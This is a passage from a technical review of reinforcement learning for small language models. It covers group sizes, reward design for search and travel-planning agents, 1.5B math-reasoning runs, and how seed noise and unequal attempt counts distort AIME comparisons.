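| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 99% |
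| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 64 thus lets a trainer use problems with about one-eighth the success rate, and raising it to 512 lowers the usable rate by another factor of eight. Going further soon requires a prohibitive amount of compute. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, 95% of groups of 512 rollouts contain no correct answer.

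For a fixed total number of rollouts, larger groups do not yield more correct answers on average, because the expected number is p times the total regardless of group size. With p = 0.01, one informative group takes about 104 rollouts at G = 8 and 135 at G = 64. Larger groups need more rollouts because they more often contain two or more successes.

A larger group also gives a lone success less weight in the update. GRPO averages over the group, so the success has a weight of √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.33 at G = 8 and 0.044 at G = 512. Larger groups contain a success more often, so the average push towards a correct answer with p = 0.001 is still about 7.5 times as strong at G = 512 as at G = 8, but this takes 64 times the rollouts. A backbone with eight times the success rate would get a slightly stronger push at G = 8, with no extra rollouts. A higher learning rate can offset the weaker push,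 but it also strengthens the effect of lucky guesses.

Real problem sets also contain many problems with success rates near 0 or 1, so 38% of rollouts in the Nvidia experiment were unusable even at G = 512. Liu and colleagues found no consistent gains from either group size on a few benchmarks, and they suggest 512 rollouts may be too few for some harder problems.

A model with a low starting success rate does not always need large groups, though. Before training, the Qwen2.5-3B model that Xing and colleagues used solved 1.1% of Countdown puzzles on one attempt and 5.5% within eight. After 500 steps of ordinary GRPO, it solved 65.9%. A small reward for format gave it some extra signal, but the puzzles also all require the same skill, so the transfer between problems described earlier was probably strong. With such transfer, later groups contain more correct answers even though G stays the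 same.

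## Small agents that search and use tools

Large groups of rollouts are hardest to run when the model is an agent, which works towards a goal over several turns and can use tools. A search agent, for example, reads a question, writes a query, receives passages from an encyclopaedia, and either searches again or answers. The whole exchange counts as one rollout and usually earns a single reward at the end.

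### Why agents are harder to train

An early mistake in a long rollout can ruin everything after it. Suppose a task takes nine tool calls and any wrong call makes it fail. A model that gets each call right 80% of the time completes the task 13% of the time, and a model that gets each call right 60% of the time completes it 1% of the time. With eight rollouts per prompt, the first model would succeed at least once on about 68% of prompts, compared with 8% for the second. Real agents can recover from some errors, so the gap is probably smaller for them.

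GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so misreading the final result also counts against the eight useful searches before it. Some researchers therefore also reward individual steps, such as each search that finds new information.

Agents also train on fewer rollouts, because each one takes more compute. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60 tool calls and 30,000 tokens per rollout. They used eight rollouts per prompt and about 40,000 per run, compared with more than five million in DeepSeek's 32B run. Even so, a run with a 1.5B model took 164 GPU-hours. The 8B web agent in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) trained on six rollouts per prompt, and the 0.8B search agent of Jayadas and colleagues trained on five.

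Unreliable tools make successes even rarer. When Wu and colleagues made tool calls fail at random during training, failure rates of up to 5% did little harm to a 3B model, but a 10% rate clearly lowered its final score. At that rate, only 39% of rollouts with nine calls would have no failed calls.

### Travel planning at 1.5B, 3B and 7B

Wu and colleagues tested how model size affects an agent's learning on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that needs many tool calls but runs cheaply on a local database. A user might ask for a seven-day trip for two through three cities in Texas, with no flights, rooms that allow smoking and a budget of $5,000. The model looks up transport, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, then writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it follows eight common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and meets every constraint the user set. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5,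 which has about a trillion parameters, succeeds on 11.8% of test queries without training on the task.

The three backbones were Qwen2.5 instruct models. Before any training, the 1.5B and 3B models solved none of the 1,000 test queries and the 7B model solved about one. At those rates, at most about 1% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. Wu and colleagues therefore began with SFT on 1,198 successful solutions by a much larger DeepSeek model. These solutions averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens each.

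They then applied GRPO with four different rewards:

- The success-only reward is 1 for a plan that meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.
- The detailed reward adds the share of common-sense rules satisfied, the share of user constraints satisfied, a point for each of the two categories satisfied in full, and a point for success.
- The category reward keeps only the points for full categories and for success.
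- The staged reward starts with the detailed reward, moves to the category reward and ends with the success-only reward.

The table shows the percentage of test queries that each model solved.

| Backbone | After SFT | Success-only | Detailed | Category | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.9 | 33.8 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.2 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 57.0 |

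Larger models learned faster, and they finished higher under every reward. With the success-only reward, the 1.5B model showed no clear improvement early in training, while the 7B model improved rapidly. The models' success rates after SFT can explain much of this. If every training query had the model's average test success rate, about 44% of the 1.5B model's groups would have contained a success at the start, compared with 83% of the 7B model's.

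The slow start had little effect on the 1.5B model's final score. With the success-only reward it reached 33.8%, 1.1 points below its best result. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most from staged rewards, but a gap that small on 1,000 queries could easily be due to chance.

Comparing algorithms gives better evidence that the 1.5B model had too little signal to learn from. With the category reward, it reached 30.1% with GRPO, 36.9% with DAPO, which discards groups with equal rewards, and 37.5% with ARPO, which branches into extra attempts where the model is uncertain. The 7B model, trained with the detailed reward, did best with GRPO, at 62.8% against about 58% for the other two.

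The difficulty of the training queries also mattered. The 3B model reached 49.9% after training on a mix of easy, medium and hard queries, but 25.9% after training on hard queries alone. Hard queries combine several constraints, so successful attempts are rare.

Wu and colleagues describe the smaller models' weaker results as "fundamental capacity limits". Their experiments don't establish this, because the smaller models also began reinforcement learning with lower success rates, and every run stopped after about 155 updates. The 1.5B model finished with about three times the success rate of Kimi-K2.5, so the task is not out of reach for a model of that size after it has seen examples and trained on the task.

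Some of the skill also carried over to question answering. Wu and colleagues tested the travel planners on seven such benchmarks, where the only tool was a Wikipedia search. The 1.5B model answered 11.5% of questions correctly after SFT and 25.6% after reinforcement learning with the category reward. A 1.5B model trained directly on question answering scored about the same, 25.0%. The detailed reward seems to have made the 7B model too specialized in travel planning, since its score on these benchmarks fell from 41.9% to 36.7%.

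### Two projects that gained nothing from reinforcement learning

SFT helped Wu and colleagues' models get started, but reinforcement learning after SFT does not always improve an agent. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained 4B and 8B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which reads both text and images. The models had to complete short browser tasks in the MiniWoB benchmark, such as clicking a menu item or filling in a field.

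After SFT, the 4B model completed 27 of 55 test episodes, or 49.1%. Gan and colleagues then ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate, the KL penalty, the clipping range, the random seed and the starting model. The best runs completed 29 episodes, a gain that chance could explain. A learning rate about three times higher than in those runs lowered success to 33.3%, and doubling that rate lowered it to zero because the agent wrote almost only invalid commands.

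Increasing the group size to 16 or 32 didn't help either, nor did moving to the larger 8B backbone. Gan and colleagues still found no reliable improvement with five times as many test episodes.

The same recipe worked on different tasks. Gan and colleagues measured the fine-tuned model's success on all 119 MiniWoB tasks, using both greedy decoding and the random sampling that GRPO uses in training, and picked ten tasks on which sampling did better. On one of them, drawing a line, greedy decoding never succeeded and sampling succeeded 58% of the time. GRPO raised greedy success on the ten tasks from 20% to 42%, and five of six runs improved. Some of that gain may only reflect an unlucky starting score, because they chose tasks on which greedy decoding had done badly.

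Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps only where sampling already beats greedy decoding, and they recommend measuring the difference before training. On the original 11 tasks, greedy decoding succeeded 49% of the time and sampling 32% to 38%. The test takes little compute and seems useful, but the original tasks might show no gain for another reason. GRPO could have raised sampled success from about 35% towards 49% without changing the most probable actions, and they scored every run with greedy decoding, which would not show that improvement.

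*Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) reports a similarly disappointing result for a video model of just under two billion parameters that answers four-option questions about ten-minute first-person videos. The model uses no tools itself, but Umapathi distilled it from one component of a larger tool-using system. Distillation raised its accuracy on held-out videos from 27.1% to 81.4%. Further training with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise, gave no reproducible gain.

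Umapathi suspects the cause was a shortage of fresh prompts. The model had already seen most of the suitable questions during SFT, so higher rewards on them would reflect memorisation. Questions from other sources did not transfer, and only about 25 videos were both new to the model and similar to the test.

This explanation is plausible. The model probably did not lack correct answers, because even random guessing among four options would produce at least one in 90% of groups of eight. On questions the model had memorised, most groups would consist entirely of correct answers and give it nothing to learn from. But Umapathi gives no scores for the reinforcement learning runs, so readers cannot compare this explanation with others. A small set of new prompts can be enough. Wu and colleagues' 3B travel planner went from 12.2% to 37.5% with only 100 queries that it had not seen in SFT.

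### A 0.8B model that learned to search

Jayadas and colleagues showed in September 2026 that reinforcement learning with very few rollouts per prompt can improve a much smaller agent. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer requires linking two to four facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, the model must first find out who directed it.

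Each rollout could use up to 10 turns and 8,192 tokens, and each search returned five passages. The update excluded the text of these passages because the model had not written it. Each step used 64 questions with five rollouts per question, so a full run of 312 steps generated about 100,000 rollouts and cost $120 to $140 in rented computing.

The researchers compared three rewards in nine training runs, three per reward with different random seeds. They tested the models on the same seven question-answering benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, only one of which supplied training data. The main measure was exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring differences such as capitalization and punctuation.

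The untrained model averaged 0.092. Every run reached at least 0.264 at its best checkpoint. The best run reached 0.352 and was still improving when it ended.

The training used no distillation and no larger model for guidance, though Alibaba may have used distillation when it built the backbone. The final score is about the same as the 0.341 that Jayadas and colleagues measured for a trained search agent based on Qwen2.5-3B, an older model with almost four times as many parameters. That agent scored 0.199 before training. The two agents also differ in training data and reward, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the newer backbone.

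### How partial credit restores a signal

The three rewards differ in how they treat a wrong answer. Exact match gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, and Search-R1, an influential earlier recipe for training search agents, uses it as the only reward. Token-F1 gives partial credit for words that the answer shares with the reference:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

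recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

token-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The third reward is token-F1, with a minimum of 0.1 for any correctly formatted rollout, even if its answer shares no words with the reference.

Suppose the reference answer is "Johns Hopkins University" and none of five rollouts matches it exactly. The table shows how the first two rewards treat the group.

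| Answer | Exact match | Token-F1 | Advantage with token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 0 | 0.80 | +1.29 |
| Johns Hopkins Hospital | 0 | 0.67 | +0.89 |
| Harvard University | 0 | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| Baltimore | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |
| No answer before the token limit | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |

With exact match, all five rewards are zero, so the group has no effect on the model. With token-F1, the update favours the first two rollouts, which probably searched in the right direction, and discourages the last two. The signal is imperfect, since "Johns Hopkins Hospital" is a different institution and "Harvard University" is slightly favoured only because it contains the word "University".

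Exact match probably left most groups without a signal early in training, when only about 4.7% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If that rate were the same for every question, 79% of groups of five would contain no exact match. The rate peaked at about 21% late in training, which on the same assumption would still leave 31% of groups without one. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true shares were probably higher.

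Partial credit cannot help when rollouts contain no answer. At the start of training, 72% to 75% of rollouts gave no valid answer, mostly because they reached the token limit. At that rate, all five rollouts in about a fifth of groups would lack a valid answer and receive no reward under any of the three reward schemes.

The table shows the best average exact match that each run reached in its first 180 steps, the longest period that all nine runs completed.

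| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Token-F1 with format minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

Exact match was the worst reward at all three seeds, even though the test measured exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, the probability that a reward named in advance would come last at every seed is 1 in 27. Jayadas and colleagues did not formally register their prediction, however, and the probability that one of the three rewards, whichever it was, would come last at every seed is 1 in 9.

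The result also depends on stopping at 180 steps. The runs with seed 44 continued to step 310, where exact match had overtaken token-F1 with the format minimum, 0.318 to 0.309. Token-F1 alone reached 0.352. Exact match may therefore slow early learning without lowering the final score, which would resemble the slow start of Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model on the success-only reward.

Partial credit seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model to finish with a usable answer. On the four benchmarks that require several facts, 22.8% of rollouts ended without one when models were trained on exact match, 12.7% with token-F1, and 5.0% with the format minimum. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the models trained on exact match were the most accurate, scoring 0.386, compared with 0.378 for token-F1 and 0.341 for the format minimum.

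This fits how the rewards work. With exact match, a wrong answer gets the same reward as running out of tokens, so the reward does little to train the model to stop searching and answer. With token-F1, a reasonable guess usually gets some reward. In the longest token-F1 run, tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while in the equivalent exact-match run they stayed at about six.

Jayadas and colleagues did not record how rewards varied within groups, so they could not confirm that all-zero groups caused the difference. Gradients were smallest with the exact-match reward at every seed, as expected from a weak signal. The team also notes that groups larger than five might solve the problem without changing the reward.

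### Limits of the 0.8B result

The experiment covers one model, one training dataset and three seeds, so it does not establish that other models below 1B parameters would learn similarly. It also does not include a comparison with SFT on the same data.

The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Jayadas and colleagues had no separate validation set. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, tested each one on all seven benchmarks and reported the best. Choosing the highest of 18 to 31 noisy scores favours lucky checkpoints. That could explain why the token-F1 reward beat the exact-match reward by only 1.2 and 1.9 points at seeds 42 and 43, but the main result, a gain from 0.092 to 0.352, is much too large to be explained this way.

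Changing the prompt also improved the model before training began. Replacing a long default instruction with a short message multiplied the untrained model's exact match by 6.6, and choosing the best of 12 short versions multiplied it by about 1.7 again. Together, these changes multiplied the score by about 11, more than reinforcement learning did. If the same factors held across the whole test suite, the model would have started at around 0.008 without them, and almost every group of five rollouts would have contained no exact matches. A better prompt raises the success rate without extra rollouts or parameters, so it is a sensible first step with a weak backbone.

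### Earlier search agents that relied on a teacher

A starting score of 0.008 would be close to that of an earlier model that learned much less from its own attempts. In *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025) started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which averaged 0.006 on the same seven benchmarks before training. Training with GRPO collapsed early. PPO was more stable and reached 0.238, but then stopped improving.

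Despite its low score, the backbone could often extract an answer from a passage, but it could not reliably carry out the sequence of reasoning, searching and answering needed to earn a reward. When Kotoge and colleagues gave it the correct passage for questions from the Natural Questions benchmark and made it answer immediately, it was right 38.6% of the time. When they let it reason first and search again if it wanted, accuracy fell to 3.4%. Its own first search query found a passage containing the answer only 0.4% of the time.

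Distillation-guided policy optimization uses a larger model as a teacher in two stages. First, the small model learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on solutions that reached the right answer. It then trains with PPO. A correct rollout receives a reward of 1, and a wrong one receives a penalty that grows with the difference between the small model's token probabilities and the teacher's. Rewards therefore differ between rollouts even when all of them are wrong.

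| Backbone and teacher | Untrained | PPO alone | Distillation alone | Distillation, then guided PPO | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3B teacher | 0.006 | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.329 | 0.353 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 7B teacher | 0.006 | 0.238 | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.385 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 8B teacher | 0.039 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.389 | 0.438 |

Most of the gain over PPO alone came from distillation, and reinforcement learning with guidance added another 3 to 4 points. With the 3B teacher, ordinary PPO after distillation reached 0.306, so the teacher's guidance on wrong answers added about 2 points. Leaving out the initial distillation lowered the best checkpoint's score by only 1 point, but training collapsed after about 800 steps. Running the teacher increased training time by only 9.5%.

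Jayadas and colleagues' best run used no teacher and scored 0.352, higher than the guided 0.5B model. The two results are compatible because the newer backbone had more parameters, better earlier training and a carefully chosen prompt, so it started with about 15 times the exact match of the older one. Even the older model learned something from reinforcement learning alone. Kotoge and colleagues' results therefore show that a teacher helped a great deal at 0.5B to 1B, but they do not show that small models need one to learn to search.

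GRPO's instability is harder to explain. GRPO collapsed for Kotoge and colleagues even after distillation and with the teacher's guidance, yet none of Jayadas and colleagues' nine runs diverged. Jayadas and colleagues used a learning rate a third of the lowest that Gan and colleagues tried, which may have helped.

### Partial credit at 3B and 7B

Larger search agents have not always benefited from partial credit. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models with PPO on a copy of the Search-R1 setup. They compared exact match, token-F1, and token-F1 with penalties of 0.1 each for never searching and never answering as rewards. The table shows average exact match on the seven benchmarks.

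| Backbone | Exact match reward | Token-F1 reward | Token-F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |

Token-F1 alone did worse than exact match because training sometimes collapsed. The model answered less and less often, though its answers stayed about as accurate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gives a missing answer the same zero as a wrong one. The penalties made a missing answer score lower than a wrong one and prevented the collapse.

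The explanation seems incomplete, since exact match also gives both cases zero. Token-F1 should encourage answering more than exact match does because it rewards partly correct answers, and in Jayadas and colleagues' runs it did make the model answer more often. The two groups used different algorithms and different generations of Qwen, and neither identified what triggers the collapse. A small reward for answering, or a small penalty for not answering, is a simple precaution because it separates finished rollouts from unfinished ones even when none is correct.

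Xu and colleagues also found that, with GRPO, the 7B model searched about once for questions that need one fact and 1.8 times for questions that need several. The 3B model settled on a single search for every question, whichever algorithm trained it, and they attribute this to its limited ability to explore. But parameter count alone cannot be the reason, because Jayadas and colleagues' 0.8B model made more than three tool calls per question after training. That model was trained only on questions that require several facts, while Xu and colleagues' training questions included many that a single search can answer.

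## 1.5B models that improved under reinforcement learning

Most of the small agents described above started with success rates near zero. The strongest evidence that small models can learn through reinforcement learning comes from mathematics models that started much higher. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same simple recipe to two 1.5B backbones and improved both by wide margins.

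### One recipe for two backbones

The first backbone was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the second was Nvidia's OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. Both had learned from stronger models' worked solutions.

He and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with no KL penalty. Each step used eight rollouts on each of 256 problems, or 2,048 rollouts in total, and each response could run to about 15,000 tokens. A simple program marked each answer right or wrong. They did not filter the roughly 17,000 training problems by difficulty, and they kept every setting, including the learning rate, fixed throughout training. Their one refinement was to raise the upper clipping limit from the common 1.2 to 1.28.

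In the published training curves, the first model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rises from 28% to 58% over 4,000 steps, and the second model's passes 70% over 3,000 steps. The final results are somewhat lower, with the first model improving from 29.9% to 52.6% and the second from 58.8% to 69.7%. Each figure averages 32 attempts per problem, so the gains are far too large to be chance variation in sampling. Both models also improved on the 2025 exam, the first from 22.4% to 38.8% and the second from 48.4% to 62.9%.

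The recipe was simple, but each run used 32 A800 processors for about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. The first model trained on about 9 million rollouts over 4,380 steps and the second on about 7 million over 3,440 steps. Both used more rollouts than DeepSeek's 32B run.

He and colleagues estimate that their first run used half the compute of ProRL-V2, a multi-stage run from the same backbone. They assume that ProRL-V2 discarded half its rollouts as uninformative. Without that assumption, the two token budgets are about equal. They also count every response in both runs as reaching the token limit. Responses in their first run averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of training, so that run probably generated about 40 billion tokens, not the estimated 140 billion.

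Groups of eight were large enough because this backbone already solved many of the training problems. Its average reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4 during training. If a wrong answer scored −1 and a correct one +1, the success rate rose from about 20% to 70%. With a 20% success rate on every problem, 83% of groups of eight would be informative, meaning they contain both correct and wrong answers. He et al. put the real share at about half, which still gives about 128 useful comparisons per step from 256 groups.

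The first model's average over nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% by step 4,380, then stayed between 54.3% and 54.6% at three later checkpoints up to step 4,860, which suggests that it was near a ceiling. The run was also sensitive to small changes. Penalizing very long answers lowered the plateau on the 2024 AIME from 55% to 50%, and adding a more lenient answer checker lowered it to 45%. He et al. ran each setting once and tested only mathematics.

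### DeepScaleR and its cheaper successors

An earlier project achieved a smaller gain with about a third of the GPU-hours. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR from the same distilled backbone on about 40,000 competition problems. They reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.8% to 43.1% after 3,800 A100 hours, which cost about $4,500.

According to the model card, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, training saved compute by raising the token limit in stages. The first 1,040 steps used a limit of 8,000 tokens and eight rollouts per problem. Later steps raised the limit to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens, with 16 rollouts per problem. The model card lists a starting score of 22.9% for the first stage, about six points below the backbone's usual score, probably because the short limit cut off long solutions.

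Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, tried to get similar results for $42. They trained the same backbone on four A40 GPUs for at most 24 hours, with six rollouts per problem. The third of the resulting models, Open-RS3, scored 46.7% on the 2024 AIME in their test.

Open-RS3 comes from step 50 of its run. By step 200, accuracy had fallen in the first two runs, and all three were producing text in mixed languages. In the first run, Dang and Ngo limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and responses averaged close to that limit at the start. Many rollouts must therefore have ended before reaching an answer. They lowered the limit to 3,584 tokens for the next two runs. This backbone's median response to a 2024 AIME problem is about 16,400 tokens, so these limits left little room for the reasoning it had learned from R1.

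The table compares the budgets. For Open-RS3, the step count is that of the released checkpoint, while the GPU-hours cover the full 24 hours.

| Run | Rollouts per problem | Token limit | Steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JustRL*, DeepSeek backbone | 8 | about 15,000 | 4,380 | about 11,500 (A800) |
| *JustRL*, Nemotron backbone | 8 | about 15,000 | 3,440 | about 11,500 (A800) |
| DeepScaleR | 8, later 16 | 8,000 to 24,000 | 1,750 | 3,800 (A100) |
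| Open-RS3 | 6 | 3,584 | 50 | 96 (A40) |

Dang and Ngo's first run would have needed about 1,500 steps to go once through 18,615 problems, which works out to about 12 problems per step. If the third run used the same batch size, Open-RS3 learned from about 3,700 rollouts. The larger *JustRL* run used roughly 2,400 times as many rollouts.

### One processor for one day

*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) tested an even smaller budget of 24 hours on one A40 processor, which costs about $7 to rent and allowed fewer than 300 updates. It used groups of eight and the same limit of 3,584 tokens.

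To fit training in memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each large weight matrix, the adapter has two narrow matrices whose product is added to the large one. The rank is the width of the narrow matrices. For a 1,536 by 1,536 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains about 1% as many numbers as the full matrix contains, and a rank-256 adapter trains about 33%.

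Khan and colleagues combined ranks 8, 64 and 256 with five backbones:

| Backbone | Training at rank 256 | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reward and MATH-500 accuracy rose | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Reward and MATH-500 accuracy rose | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Reward rose from near zero to double digits | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unstable; MATH-500 accuracy fell sharply | 3.8% | 4.8% |
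| Qwen3-0.6B | Reward nearly collapsed | 9.4% | 8.5% |

The AIME scores come from the best checkpoint for each backbone, which may not be from the rank-256 run. At rank 8, most models barely changed. Khan and colleagues conclude that high-rank adapters help general-purpose models learn, while noisy updates easily damage specialised models.

The AIME results support this only weakly. The one clear gain, for DeepScaleR, depends on a baseline of 28.9%, whereas other groups measured 37% to 43% for the same model. On the 2025 exam, DeepScaleR rose from 17.7% to 28.1%, but two other groups measured about 30% without further training. A short token limit during testing could explain both the low baseline and the gain, since further training within 3,584 tokens would have taught the model to finish sooner. The scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama match their baselines to within 0.1 points on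 all nine measures. Random sampling from a changed model would normally produce larger differences, so the test may have used models very close to the originals.

The effect of rank is also unsettled. *Structure Over Scale* found that raising the rank past a threshold made GRPO training collapse at moderate batch sizes, which fits the two failures at rank 256. But Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* says that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at small ranks if the learning rate is about ten times higher. Khan and colleagues ran each combination once and used the same learning rate for every rank, so the stagnation at rank 8 may have come from a learning rate that was too low.

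### Chance on a 30-question exam

Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few lucky answers can look like a large improvement. If a model solves each problem with a probability of 0.3, the number it solves in one pass has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 2.5 problems, or 8.4 points.

Real scores vary less because a model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the distilled 1.5B backbone with ten random seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If two equally good models with this spread are each tested once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.8 = 6.8 points, so they would differ by more than 10 points about one time in seven. Averaging ten test runs for each model reduces that standard deviation to about 2.1 points.

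Hochlehnert and colleagues used ten seeds to re-test nine 1.5B models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the distilled backbone. They concluded that most showed no meaningful improvement and that only DeepScaleR improved reliably across benchmarks. The three Open-RS models scored 0.2 to 2.6 points above the backbone on the 2024 AIME. DeepScaleR scored 8.3 points above it on the 2024 exam and 8.0 on the 2025 exam.

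Their verdict may be slightly harsh on two other models, STILL-3 and FastCuRL. These gained 6.0 and 7.6 points on the 2024 exam, more than chance would usually produce in ten-seed averages. The gains on the 2025 exam were smaller, at 1.7 and 4.7 points.

Open-RS3's score of 46.7% is 3.7 standard deviations above its re-tested average of 29.7%, so seed luck alone is unlikely to explain it. Differences in hardware can add to the error. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran an Open-RS model on five computing clusters, its score varied by up to 8 points. Dang and Ngo also chose the checkpoint from a run whose performance was about to decline, which favours lucky results.

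A second single-pass test gave a score almost as high. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) measured 43.3% for Open-RS3 and 23.3% for its backbone, but this 20-point gap shrank to 1 point in the ten-seed test. They used the same evaluation software as Dang and Ngo, so both tests may have used the same default seed and drawn the same lucky samples. Their own best model, trained with LoRA for $9, also scored 43.3% in a single pass, so that result needs the same caution.

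### Unequal numbers of attempts

Some comparisons also give the trained model more attempts than its backbone. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that researchers often report pass@k for the trained model and pass@1 or pass@5 for the backbone. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 83%, so comparing its pass@5 with its own pass@1 would show a 53-point gain without any training.

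Tu and colleagues re-tested published models with the same prompts and answer checker, averaging 32 attempts per problem for each model. The table compares their 2024 AIME scores with the reported scores and those from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Model | Reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled backbone | 28.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
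| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| ProRL, first version | 48.1 | Not tested | 45.6 |

In both re-tests, Open-RS3 was about as good as its backbone and DeepScaleR was better. ProRL, which trained for 2,450 steps, kept almost all of its reported gain. The original tests also used different prompts and sampling settings, so the number of attempts does not account for all of these differences.

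Tu and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each MATH-500 question and let it continue, it reached the correct answer 58% of the time, but it never did so on the 2025 AIME. The 1.5B model from the same family may have seen the same problems, so its gains on MATH-500 are weaker evidence.

### Separating distillation from long training

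The 1.5B models that clearly improved on the AIME all started from a backbone trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and their reinforcement learning runs lasted from about 1,700 to more than 4,000 steps. The Open-RS models also started from such a backbone, but their runs were shorter.

The next table separates the two factors as far as the published results allow. The first four rows are Hochlehnert and colleagues' averages over ten seeds, and the rest are from He and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero-1.5B by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without distillation.

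| Model | Distilled start | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | None | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Oat-Zero-1.5B | No | Yes | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | None | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| DeepScaleR | Yes | 1,750 steps | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| *JustRL*, DeepSeek backbone | Yes | 4,380 steps | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | Yes | None | 58.8 | 48.4 |
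| *JustRL*, Nemotron backbone | Yes | 3,440 steps | 69.7 | 62.9 |

Distillation raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 17 points on the 2024 exam, while reinforcement learning without distillation raised it by 5. A long reinforcement learning run after distillation added another 23 points, so the distilled model had not reached the limit of what a 1.5B model can do.

On the AIME, the choice of distilled backbone mattered more than the long training run. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B scored higher before any reinforcement learning than the DeepSeek model did after 15 days of it. But the trained DeepSeek model did better on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, scoring 51.5% to the untrained Nemotron model's 26.9%.

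Distillation also made the models reason at greater length. In tests by Tu and colleagues, the median response to a 2024 AIME problem was about 1,100 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and about 1,200 for Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had reinforcement learning but no distillation. The distilled model's median was 16,400 tokens. Later reinforcement learning could refine and shorten this long reasoning, as in DeepScaleR, whose median was 9,800. The short pretraining passages mentioned earlier may explain why Oat-Zero-1.5B did not develop long solutions by itself.

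Small models still improve on easier problems without distillation. Oat-Zero-1.5B rose from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500, close to the 74.7% scored by Alibaba's instruct version. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-0.5B from 35.6% to 48.5% on GSM8K.

The number of steps matters because reasoning seems to improve more slowly than format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during training and found that about 86% of the total change in their strength came in the first 50 steps, when the model was mostly learning the answer format. After training appeared to have levelled off, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. A 50-step run like the one behind Open-RS3 would mostly capture the early change, and a distilled model that already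 writes in the right format has little to gain from that change.

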